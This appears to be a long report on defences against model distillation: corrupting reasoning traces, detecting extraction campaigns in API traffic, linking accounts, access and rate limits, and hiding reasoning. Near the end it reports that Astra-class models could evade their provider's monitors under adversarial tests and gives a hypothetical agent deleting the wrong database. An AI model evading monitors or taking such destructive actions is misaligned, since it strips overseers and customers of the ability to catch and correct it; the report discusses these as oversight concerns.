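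*Antidistillation is Cheap*, from November 2026, describes a method that keeps the model's reasoning but corrupts its style. The researchers asked a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer 200 questions normally and then again in a particular style. They recorded the numbers that pass between the model's layers, averaged them for each set of answers, and took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference to the same numbers while the model writes pushes its text towards that style. Because the change is inside the model, a user cannot cancel it by asking for plain language.

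The paper uses four styles:

- informal thinking aloud
- a digression on an unrelated subject
- a wrong start that the model later corrects
- dense jargon

The provider switches between four ways of changing its answers from one request to the next. Preparing all four took less than five minutes, and answering a sample of 20 problems took 18% longer than normal. On GSM8K, three of the four student models lost about 9 to 11% in accuracy, and the strongest, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7%. The digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%.

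### Hiding the defence, and cleaning it away

A copier who notices a defence can respond to it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a provider should change as few tokens as possible. The paper proves that if the provider adds random noise of average squared size *σ*² to the token scores at *k* positions, the output distribution diverges from the original by at most *kσ*²/2. The limit for ten changes is therefore one-twentieth of the limit for 200 changes of the same size. This upper limit shows that sparse changes are hard to detect statistically, but it doesn't prove that numerous changes are easy to detect.

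Hartman and colleagues' method, TraceGuard, removes sentences that determine where the reasoning goes next, such as "Wait, I made a mistake" or a proposal to try another approach. It finds them by looking for typical words, so it needs no proxy student. It leaves the calculations and the final answer intact. They report that student models learn less from the altered traces than from the originals. But removing such sentences may not always hurt a copier, since Zhang and colleagues found that student models sometimes learned more from traces without backtracking.

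Stylistic corruption is also meant to go unnoticed, so that the copier keeps paying for poor data. Repetition loops appeared in 0.5% of the altered answers, compared with 10.4% under antidistillation sampling, and about 1% lacked a final answer, compared with 19.5%. The copier would notice the deception after training a model on the data, and a cautious copier could find out sooner by training a small test model early.

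Concealment matters less if the copier routinely cleans every answer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* tested this on its own defence. An older paraphrasing program, which replaces words and reorders sentences, left most of the protection in place. A general-purpose Qwen model with 14 billion parameters removed the protection when the researchers asked for a plain, consistent rewrite. The answers with digressions, false starts and jargon even became easier to learn from. The researchers suggest this happened because these answers were longer and gave the rewriting model more detail to work with.

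The paper proposes tying the corruption more closely to the content, so that a rewriting model can't separate the two. A human reader would have the same trouble, which brings back the original conflict. Dao and colleagues have not tested their adapter against paraphrasing. They did test a simpler form of cleaning, in which the copier discards the fifth of the traces that its own base model predicts least well. With the teacher at about 90% accuracy, this raised the student's score only from 55.5% to 56.4%. With the teacher at 65%, where the defence was strongest, the score rose from 34.2% to 44.6%.

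### Small models and mathematics problems

The teachers in these experiments had at most 12 billion parameters and the students at most 8 billion. Most of the tasks were mathematics problems with one checkable answer. The companies that providers accuse of distillation train far larger models, and larger scale could help either the provider or the copier.

Qwen3-8B's smaller losses suggest that a larger student may be harder to mislead. A copier's larger model may also respond differently from the provider's proxy, and the choice of proxy matters even in small experiments. When Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter proxy with a proxy half the size, without changing the strength of antidistillation sampling, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. They had to adjust the strength to make the teacher usable again. But several of the accused companies publish their models' parameters,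 so a provider could use a suspected copier's own earlier model as the proxy, though these papers do not test that at scale.

Cleaning may also be harder when the model being copied is a leading one. The Qwen model that removed the stylistic corruption was slightly larger than the teacher whose answers it rewrote. Someone copying a leading model has no equally capable model to clean its answers, though tidying up a solution takes less ability than finding it.

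Mathematics problems also suit antidistillation unusually well, because a defence can damage the explanation without changing the answer. It has less freedom to alter programs or an agent's commands, since changing the text often changes what the computer does. Coding and agentic work were among the main targets of the campaigns that Anthropic described. *Antidistillation is Cheap* reports that its method had a much weaker effect on multiple-choice questions, where students need the teacher's reasoning less, than on mathematics.

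Little is public about how providers use such methods. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to that analysis, Anthropic's API silently added definitions of nonexistent tools to some sessions, so that a transcript copied from one of them would contain false material. The code does not show how much this hinders a copier.

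### Altering answers only for suspected copiers

A provider could spare most customers by altering answers only when it suspects copying. *Antidistillation is Cheap* assumes this arrangement, and its result depends on how many of the copier's requests the provider recognises. When the researchers altered half of the training answers or fewer, the student did about as well as without a defence. The effect became pronounced only when they altered at least three-quarters. A copier who spreads requests over thousands of accounts would need to keep only half of those requests from being suspected.

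The provider could also wrongly suspect honest customers, who would then receive digressions, false starts or jargon. They would not be told that anything had changed, so they would have no reason to appeal. A customer whose request is refused or whose account is closed at least knows that something is wrong. The paper does not measure this harm to honest customers.

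## Detecting extraction in API traffic

A provider has to identify suspected copiers before it can close their accounts or alter only their answers. It can examine a customer's queries, the account's activity over several weeks, and what the account has in common with others. Karchmer's theorem implies that inspecting the queries alone will not always be enough.

| Level | What goes in | What comes out | Typical response |
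|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | The prompt, the model's reply and any tool calls | A score for how likely the exchange is to be an extraction attempt | Block the exchange |
| Account | Its requests over days or weeks, with their volume, timing and subjects | A score for the account | Limit, review or close the account |
| Network | Payment details, network addresses, timing and request patterns from many accounts | Groups of accounts that probably share an operator | Close the whole group |

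At each level the provider has to choose a threshold. A lower one catches more copiers and flags more honest customers.

### Early detectors for image classifiers

The first detectors protected image classifiers by looking for unusual inputs. Many copiers then had few real images, so they made more by slightly altering the ones they had. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures how far each new image lies from an account's earlier ones and raises an alarm if those distances depart from the bell-shaped distribution typical of ordinary use. This can expose near-duplicates, but a copier with a large collection of ordinary photographs doesn't need to make them.

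Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, tested PRADA and their own detector, ADD, against copiers of that sort. The copier sent images from a public dataset, while honest customers sent images like those in the classifier's training data. They set each detector to catch 95% of the copier's queries and measured the share of customers' queries it flagged by mistake. The table compares the results.

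| Customers' images | Copier's images | PRADA, false positives | ADD, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 95.6% | 0% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 95.2% | 0% |
| Photographs in 10 classes | Photographs in 100 classes | 95.5% | 0% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | Photographs in 10 classes | 70.2% | 11.1% |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 17.7% | 0% |

In three of the five tests, PRADA did no better than randomly flagging 95% of all queries.

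ADD compares an account's recent queries with the data that the classifier learned from. For each account it stores the classifier's internal description of the last few images, a list of numbers called features. It groups these by the label the classifier gave and compares each group's average and spread with those of the training images under that label. For a single feature, the distance is

(*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₐ)² + (*σ*ₜ − *σ*ₐ)²

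where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the standard deviation, *t* stands for the training data and *a* for the account. The account's score is the average of these distances over the labels, weighted by the number of images in each group.

Looking at several queries together reveals differences too small to notice in a single query. If a feature averages 0 in the training data with a standard deviation of 1, a single image that scores 0.5 is unremarkable, but an average of 0.5 over 64 images is very unusual, because by chance such an average typically strays from 0 by only 1/√64, or 0.125.

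ADD depends on what Mei and colleagues call their fundamental assumption, that customers' images resemble the training data more than a copier's do. When customers sent digits from a different source, its false-positive rate rose to 8%, and to 14% when they also sent only three of the ten digits. A copier can exploit this assumption by mixing in images that look like a customer's. Comparing more queries at once makes the averages more reliable, but it can also let the copier get more queries through for each customer-like image it has.

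The assumption that a copier's requests fall outside the model's training data is mostly wrong for a chatbot. Its training data covers nearly everything that people write about, including the working code or chemistry explanations a copier might request. The provider has to compare each account with other customers' accounts instead, and look for the kinds of request that are most useful for training a copy.

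### What a request reveals

The Frontier Model Forum lists several such requests. A copier may ask a model to set out its reasoning on a hard problem, criticise and improve a given line of reasoning, grade an answer and explain the grade in full, or produce large amounts of synthetic training data. The Forum adds that each of these requests has innocent uses, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge". For example, students ask for worked solutions, and companies use one model to grade another's answers before they release a product.

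Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had built classifiers to recognise attempts to draw out reasoning for use as training data. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, it found grading tasks and requests to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also published an approximation of a prompt that campaigns had used, for Claude to act as a data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest customer could easily have written that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

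Classifiers that check one request at a time work best when the request itself breaks a rule, such as by trying to obtain hidden reasoning. They can do little about someone who copies a model by asking ordinary questions and collecting the answers.

### What an account's history adds

An account's requests may show a pattern over weeks that isn't visible in any single request. Anthropic names three hallmarks of distillation: huge volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is valuable for training.

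The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare each account's usage with the price of its subscription. A subscription usually has a fixed price, and one person seldom uses the full allowance. The agencies report that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and accounts with the throughput of a large business.

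Some honest customers fit these descriptions. A retailer that asks a model to classify two million product reviews will send a huge number of repetitive prompts, possibly from a new account and possibly at full speed from the first hour. The provider can ask the retailer what it is doing, which is practical for a handful of large accounts.

Copiers can avoid standing out by spreading their requests across many accounts. A campaign that needs 10 million exchanges must make a million per account with ten accounts, but only 500 with 20,000. Spreading requests also makes patterns in their content harder to detect. Suppose a measured feature averages 0 for customers and 0.5 for a copier, with a standard deviation of 1 as before. Over 64 requests, the difference is four times the usual variation in an account's average. In OpenAI's July case, the suspicious users averaged only four prompts each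 on the two peak days. Over four requests, the difference is no larger than the usual variation, and about one honest account in six would stray that far in the same direction.

### Linking accounts

If the provider can discover that many accounts belong to the same group, it can pool their requests. The July users sent about 16,000 prompts in total. In a pool of that size, a shift of 0.5 is more than 60 times the usual variation. Evidence too weak to use against any one account would therefore be overwhelming against the group.

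A provider can link accounts through whatever their operator reuses. Anthropic found that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing, as if a program were distributing work among them. Shared servers and network addresses can link accounts too. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes.

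Unrelated accounts can also look linked by coincidence. Everyone in a university may appear to use the same network address, and thousands of customers may run the same programming tool, which sends identical instructions for each of them. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a signal that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a billion would still produce 500 false links. Providers therefore need several signals that link the same accounts, or a single one that strangers rarely share, such as a payment card.

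Even a correct link can include other people's requests. If a pool of 16,000 requests came from a proxy network and only a fifth were the copier's, the average shift would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, still about 13 times the usual variation. The provider could be confident that the network carried unusual traffic without knowing which requests were the copier's. At this scale, the requests of a harmless group, such as 4,000 Portuguese accountants, would differ just as clearly from the average, so the provider also has to know which differences indicate copying.

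日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses the characteristics of requests and accounts to trace connections, and closes whole groups of accounts when it finds a violation. It closes several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number grew sharply over the summer of 2026. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began. At the peak rate of the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, an account would have made about 70 exchanges in two hours.

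### Why most flags can be wrong

Ban counts measure how active a provider is, but not how often its bans are correct. Copiers are rare among customers, so even a detector that is seldom wrong about any one customer can flag more legitimate customers than copiers.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 belong to copiers. Its detector catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 450 copiers' accounts and about 1,000 of the other 999,500, so only about 31% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers.

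A second check, such as examining the payments and infrastructure of accounts flagged for their requests, can improve this a great deal. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 428 copiers and 50 customers remain flagged, so 90% of the remaining flags are right. The second check also clears some copiers, so the two checks together catch about 86% of them.

These results depend heavily on how many copiers there are. The table keeps both checks the same and changes only that number.

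| Copiers' accounts per million | Copiers flagged by first check | Customers flagged by first check | Share of flags that are right | Share after second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 46% |
| 500 | 450 | 1,000 | 31% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 995 | 82% | 99% |

When a copier opens more accounts, a detector usually catches a smaller share of them, because each account makes fewer requests. If that share stayed the same, each flag would be more likely to be correct, because the copier would hold a larger proportion of all accounts.

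The second check also has to avoid repeating the first check's mistakes. A software company that generates test data may trigger the first check with its repetitive prompts, and a second check that measures repetition in a different way will probably flag the company too. In the example with 500 copiers, if the second check kept half of the false flags, only 46% of the remaining flags would be correct.

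At the volumes OpenAI reports, small differences in accuracy affect many people. If a provider closed 10,000 accounts in a week and 99% of its decisions were right, 100 customers would lose their accounts by mistake. At 90%, the number would be 1,000. OpenAI has not published what share of its bans are correct, and the outside evidence is anecdotal. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, collected users' reports of mass bans on 8 November. Many came from people who had resold API credit, shared accounts or run proxies, but some users said they had only used their own account normally. OpenAI had not explained the bans, and a crackdown on distillation was one of several guesses.

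In the forum post *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a business customer said OpenAI had banned the company for distillation, although it used the models only for database reports and image analysis. The customer also said the company had noticed $100 of unexpected usage a week earlier and replaced its API key. If someone had stolen the key, the detector may have correctly flagged extraction traffic that the company didn't send. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the complaint, and customers who break the rules also deny it.

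### What Anthropic's false-positive rate measures

Anthropic has published a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% for the two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. 日本時事新聞 describes this as the share of legitimate requests that the classifier stops by mistake. The figure in the example is similar but measures something different. Anthropic's rate does not show how many honest customers lose their accounts, or how well Anthropic recognises copiers who collect ordinary answers.

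A classifier that rarely blocks legitimate requests can still block most heavy users at least once. If it wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests at random, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one block. A provider that closed accounts after a single block would therefore lose most of its busiest customers. It could instead close accounts after ten blocks in 1,000 requests, which would happen by chance to about one customer in nine million. A copier with 5% of its requests blocked would average 50 blocks per 1,000 requests and be easy to identify.

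Errors are unlikely to be random, however. A mathematics tutoring service that constantly asks for worked explanations might have 2% of its requests blocked, and it would exceed the limit of ten every time. A low average can hide such cases. If 1% of legitimate traffic came from customers who had 5% of their requests blocked, and no one else had any blocked, the overall rate would be 0.05%, so Anthropic could meet its published figure while those customers found the service unreliable. A breakdown by type of customer would show this.

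According to 许, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September 2026, but only when the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits.

### Missed campaigns

A provider can estimate its false positives by reviewing a sample of the accounts it has flagged. Missed copiers are much harder to count, because nothing distinguishes their accounts from the others. If 50 copiers escaped detection among 1,000,000 accounts, a random audit of 10,000 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and the auditor might not recognise it. An audit would also miss copiers who buy transcripts from intermediaries, because they have no account.

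Providers therefore know how many campaigns they have caught, but not what share of all campaigns that is. They also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly, because copiers pay for access. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

Seeded tests could help a provider estimate how many extraction campaigns it misses. The provider would have a separate team run mock campaigns without warning its detection staff, then count how many the staff found. If they found 30 of 40, the estimated detection rate would be 75%. Twelve real campaigns found in the same period would then imply about 16 in total, four of them missed. With only 40 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, so the total could be anywhere from 14 to 20. The test team can also imitate only the methods it knows about, and the campaigns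 that escape notice may well use others, so the estimated detection rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

Two companies could get a second estimate by comparing the campaigns they detected, as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose both companies face the same set of campaigns. One detects 40, the other detects 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second company detected half of the first company's 40, so if it was equally likely to detect the others, its 30 would be half of the total. The total would then be 60, of which the two companies together detected 50 and missed 10. In practice, clumsy campaigns are easier for both companies to detect, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

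### Joining signals and acting on networks

A provider can probably gain more by combining the evidence it already has than by perfecting any single detector. In the example with 500 copiers in a million accounts, the odds that a given account belongs to a copier start at 1 to 1,999. A signal that is ten times as common among copiers as among customers multiplies those odds by ten, which is not enough to justify closing an account. Three such signals, if independent, raise the probability to 33%, and a fourth raises it to 83%.

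Combining the signals into one score also keeps evidence that separate thresholds discard. An account that falls just under the limits for suspicious requests, volume and shared infrastructure would pass three separate detectors, but a combined score would flag it.

A provider that has found part of a network must decide how long to wait before closing the accounts. Closing them immediately limits what the copier collects, but it also warns the operator, who can replace them. According to the agencies, copiers' software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Waiting lets the provider find more of the network and close the accounts together, but the copier continues to collect data. At the peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a week's delay would have given the operators of the Alibaba campaign about 20 million exchanges.

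Closing a whole network also closes accounts with little direct evidence against them. A provider could instead close only the accounts with strong links to the operator and limit usage on the rest until it has reviewed them. This would matter in cases like OpenAI's in July, where the company could attribute only a core cluster of the activity.

### Sharing evidence between companies

According to the agencies, copiers spread their work over several providers and cloud platforms so that no single company sees all of it. The evidence about one account can also be split between companies. When a customer reaches Claude through a cloud platform, for example, that platform may hold the payment details while Anthropic sees the pattern of requests. The agencies advise model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to correlate what they observe.

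Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information about preventing adversarial distillation. The three companies founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, which gives them an established channel for sharing it.

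The most useful indicators for companies to share are details that an operator reuses and unrelated users would not, such as a server address, a card number or a distinctive prompt template. A company that receives one can search its own records for it and may find a network weeks earlier than it would have alone. The benefit fades as operators learn to use different cards and servers with each company.

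Privacy law limits what the companies can exchange. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, network addresses and payment details usually count as personal data when they relate to an individual. Preventing fraud or protecting a network can be a lawful reason to share them, but a company may share only what that purpose requires. Sharing the text of suspicious requests is harder to justify, particularly when the requests came through a reseller and may contain other people's personal data.

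Companies can reduce the exposure by comparing hashes, which are scrambled versions of the identifiers, instead of the originals. Simple hashing protects network addresses poorly, because the older and still common format has only about 4.3 billion of them, and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. A cryptographic method called private set intersection is safer because it lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

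Detection inside a single company also raises privacy questions, because account-level methods need a history of requests. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not store their prompts. The provider can still classify each request as it arrives, but it has fewer past requests to compare it with. Storing numerical features instead of text, as ADD does with images, would preserve part of the evidence, but those features can reveal something about the original text.

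Competition law affects what AI companies can share about suspected extraction, because they are rivals. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity information, such as attack signatures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement applies less clearly to distillation, since the suspected attacker may be both a paying customer and a competitor. Sharing a list of suspicious server addresses is fairly safe, but sharing prices, customer lists or business plans is not. An agreement among leading providers to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott, so each company has good reason to decide independently about every account.

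Having each company decide separately also limits the effect of mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a customer and two others copy the ban, the customer loses access to all three. The first company may then treat the copied bans as confirmation of its own, even though there is no new evidence.

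## Controlling access and what it costs legitimate users

Detection starts only after a copier has an account and has begun to collect answers. A provider can act earlier by deciding who may open an account and how much each account may do. These rules make accounts harder to get and more expensive to replace, but honest customers have to satisfy them too.

### From open sign-up to no release

The table arranges the main policies from the most open to the most closed. Providers usually combine several of them.

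| Policy | What a copier must overcome | Who else it shuts out or deters |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sign-up | The small effort of creating more email addresses | Almost nobody |
| Payment check | The need for many working payment cards | People without an accepted card |
| Identity verification | The need for a real person or registered business behind each account | People without suitable documents, and people with good reasons for privacy |
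| Regional limits | The need to appear to be elsewhere, usually through a reseller | Every honest user in the excluded region |
| Vetted customers only | A review of the organisation and its purpose | Individuals, small companies and anyone whose work does not fit the criteria |
| No release | The security around the provider's own systems and staff | Everyone outside the company |

If sign-up is anonymous, a banned copier can return within minutes. Payment checks slow this down because the provider can limit how many accounts share a card. If the limit were three, the 3,500 accounts that carried the Alibaba campaign's traffic at its peak would have needed about 1,200 cards. But proxy operators have used stolen cards, so some of the cost falls on the cards' owners.

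Identity verification ties an account to a person or company that the provider can ban permanently. *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that Anthropic is introducing for certain capabilities and as part of its "routine platform integrity checks". Individuals must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone registering an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data.

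These checks make replacing an account much more expensive, but not impossible. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax already operated a proxy service through a shell company, so a determined copier can evidently get a business registration. Some honest people will fail the same checks. A refugee may have only a temporary paper document, and a volunteer software project may have no registration number. A journalist may have the documents but not want a record connecting her name to her questions. Checking only some accounts spares most customers, but makes it more important that the trigger for a check is accurate.

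Anthropic bans sales of Claude in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. The ban shuts out students and small developers as well as the companies Anthropic accuses of copying. Honest users who have no other way to reach Claude become customers of proxy networks, where their requests help hide those of the copiers.

Discounted and special-purpose accounts create a similar difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often came through these routes. Students, researchers and new companies therefore face extra checks, although they often have the least money and administrative help.

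A provider can also restrict access to some of a model's capabilities. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported a similar decision at OpenAI, which was worried about hacking rather than copying. Restricting access this way can keep copiers away from the most dangerous outputs, but they can still collect ordinary coding and reasoning data from the public version.

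Keeping a model entirely inside the company prevents outsiders from copying it through an API, but it also means that nobody outside can use or independently test it. An intruder or a disloyal employee could still steal the parameters.

### Limits on quantity and price

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. To collect 10 million exchanges in 30 days, a copier needs at least 334 accounts if each can make 1,000 requests a day, and 3,334 if each can make 100. The stricter limit would also interrupt a programmer whose agent makes several hundred requests in an afternoon. Providers can raise the limit as an account builds a record of ordinary use, but a new business with a large job then has to wait or ask for an exception.

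Higher prices affect everyone in proportion to use. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to distil it into smaller models. That much output from Fable 5.2 would cost $160,000, a modest sum for a company training a competitive model. Doubling the price would probably not deter such a company, but it would double every honest customer's bill. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50, so the newer model's lower prices helped both customers and would-be copiers.

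A copier pays once for data it can reuse indefinitely, while a customer who relies on the API pays every month. Charging more per request as volume grows would target heavy users, many of them ordinary businesses, and a copier can stay at the lowest rate by splitting requests among accounts. A copier who uses stolen cards or someone else's API key pays nothing.

### Calibrated proof of work

A more selective approach requires heavy computation from customers only for suspicious requests. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposed making a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzle becomes harder as the account appears to draw more information from the model.

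The puzzles use a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The server sends a short text, and the customer's computer adds different endings to it until the hash begins with *k* zeros. Each attempt has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of success, so the customer needs 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million when *k* = 20. Each additional zero doubles the expected work. The server checks the answer by computing one hash.

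To choose *k*, the server estimates how much information the account has obtained. The researchers trained up to 250 additional classifiers on the provider's data and had them vote on each query. An answer reveals little about the training data if nearly all the classifiers agree, for example that an image is a seven, and more if they split almost evenly. The server adds up these estimates for the account and compares the total with what it would expect from an ordinary user who had sent the same number of queries. It then sets the time the puzzle should take to *a*ˣ, where *x* is the difference between the two totals. With the researchers' value of *a* = 1.0075, the time doubles for every 93 units of difference.

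They tested the method on image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits and one for photographs in ten classes. The table gives the total time for all the queries and the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers. The first row for each classifier represents a legitimate user, although the same answers could train a copy.

| Classifier | Images sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
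|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Digits | Ordinary digits, with more efficient training | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| Digits | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Digits | Synthetic images | 2 million | 4.0 hours | 76.9 hours | 95.2% |
| Photographs | Ordinary photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
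| Photographs | Ordinary photographs, with more efficient training | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Photographs | Photographs of other subjects | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |

The method delays users who send unusual data. The legitimate users waited 14% longer for digits and 23% longer for photographs, while copiers with unusual images waited up to 289 times as long. But the most accurate copy of each classifier came from a copier who sent ordinary images and waited hardly any longer than a legitimate user.

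Even the long delays cost little money. If one processor core rents for five cents an hour, 5.9 hours of puzzles cost about 30 cents, and 23.9 hours cost about $1.20. The provider could make the puzzles harder, but that would also raise costs for legitimate users who sometimes send unusual images, and people with slow computers would wait longer than people with fast ones.

Multiple accounts weaken the method further. At a difference of 930 units, the formula gives a puzzle of about 1,000 seconds. If the copier divides those units equally among ten accounts, each faces a puzzle of about two seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately instead of adding up an account's history, but they left implementing and testing this to future work. Adapting the method to a chatbot would also require a new way to estimate information, since training up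 to 250 extra language models to set puzzle difficulty would be far too expensive. A provider with a reliable estimate could instead charge suspicious accounts more money, which would avoid wasting electricity on puzzles.

### When the provider cannot see the end user

An access check vets the account holder, who may not be the person writing the prompts. Customers can use Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and proxy networks use several of these routes at once. A strict check on one route therefore achieves little if it is easier to get an account on another.

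Anthropic has extended some controls to the cloud platforms, but what counts as an account varies. Its technical page *Preserved thinking* explains that, for the rules on reasoning traces, an account can mean an organisation, an Amazon account or a single Google Cloud project. The API can discard a trace that came from an account no longer in good standing. This makes it harder to continue old transcripts after a ban, but it does not affect answers the copier has already received in readable form.

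Model-routing services offer many companies' models through one interface and forward users' requests under their own accounts. A provider could require these services to verify their users and attach a code to each user's requests, so that its detectors could tell users apart without the provider learning their names. Complying would place some burden on honest routers, but a dishonest reseller could make up the codes, so the provider would still need audits or other evidence.

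Identity checks do not stop an attacker who uses stolen credentials, because the account's real owner has already passed them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, which conflicts with contracts that forbid storing a customer's data. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system that stores the data needed for monitoring in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. It planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. This could reduce the conflict between privacy and detection, although customers would have to operate and secure the additional storage.

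### New work for developers

Anthropic's restrictions on editing a conversation show how a defence against copying can disrupt ordinary software. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that each encrypted reasoning trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if any of these has changed. The rule first applied to new accounts on models such as Opus 5.5, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to every API account.

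Honest developers change conversations partway through for practical reasons. An agent that works for several hours may run out of space for its conversation, so its software replaces the older messages with a summary. It may also insert a reminder or give the agent a new tool halfway through a task. Anthropic offers features that do some of this without breaking the check, but several are still in beta, and developers have to rewrite their integrations to use them.

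As a stopgap, a developer can tell the API to remove the affected traces and continue. The model then works without its earlier reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase output tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, repeating 25,000 tokens of reasoning costs the developer an extra dollar. Moving a session between unlinked accounts can cause similar delay and expense.

Anthropic replies that it started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. It also says that the API can reuse earlier computation when conversations are unchanged, which lowers costs and response times. Its own products, including Claude Code, handle the change automatically, but an independent company that sells a competing coding agent has to handle it itself.

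Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. Suppose a customer sends a million requests a month at 20 cents each, and a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. If Anthropic charged full price for every blocked request, the mistakes would account for $200 of a $200,000 bill. The interruption could cost much more if one of the blocked requests stopped an overnight job. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledged the effects on legitimate users, including the integrations they have to update. Anthropic presents the charges as a way to make repeated extraction attempts expensive.

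### Supervising an agent without its reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for developers to catch its mistakes. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear a test database. The agent can't find it and wrongly assumes that a database with a similar name is the right one. The full reasoning trace would show this assumption before the agent issued a command. Without the trace, the company sees only the command to delete the data, which may look correct if the person or program checking it doesn't recognise the name.

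O'Shei, who writes about building AI systems, objects to hiding reasoning, arguing that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He accepts that reasoning traces are not completely reliable, but says they often show the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong.

OpenAI's practice supports part of his argument. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that keeping its models' reasoning open to monitoring is a core goal of its research. It also reports that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. A readable trace is therefore useful but fallible evidence, and the provider has evidence that its customers lack.

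Providers can reasonably reply that an outsider could use the same traces to train a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic says, for example, that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Customers also still have summaries and can inspect an agent's commands before allowing them to run.

As a compromise, the provider could run a customer's chosen monitor on the full trace and return only a warning. For example, the customer could have the monitor stop the agent if the trace includes a plan to access a production database. The provider would have to limit the detail in the warnings, since a copier could otherwise use them to reconstruct the trace. The customer would also have to trust the provider to run the monitor properly. Approved organisations could receive full traces under contract, but small developers would probably not qualify.

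### Effects on research and competition

Safety researchers often use a model in ways that resemble copying. A team studying refusals might send 20,000 variations of the same question, and a team studying whether a model's explanations are honest would want its reasoning as well as its answers. Both teams could trigger a detector or hit a rate limit. If access requires approval, the provider decides who may examine its product, and researchers may hesitate to publish criticism that could put their next application at risk.

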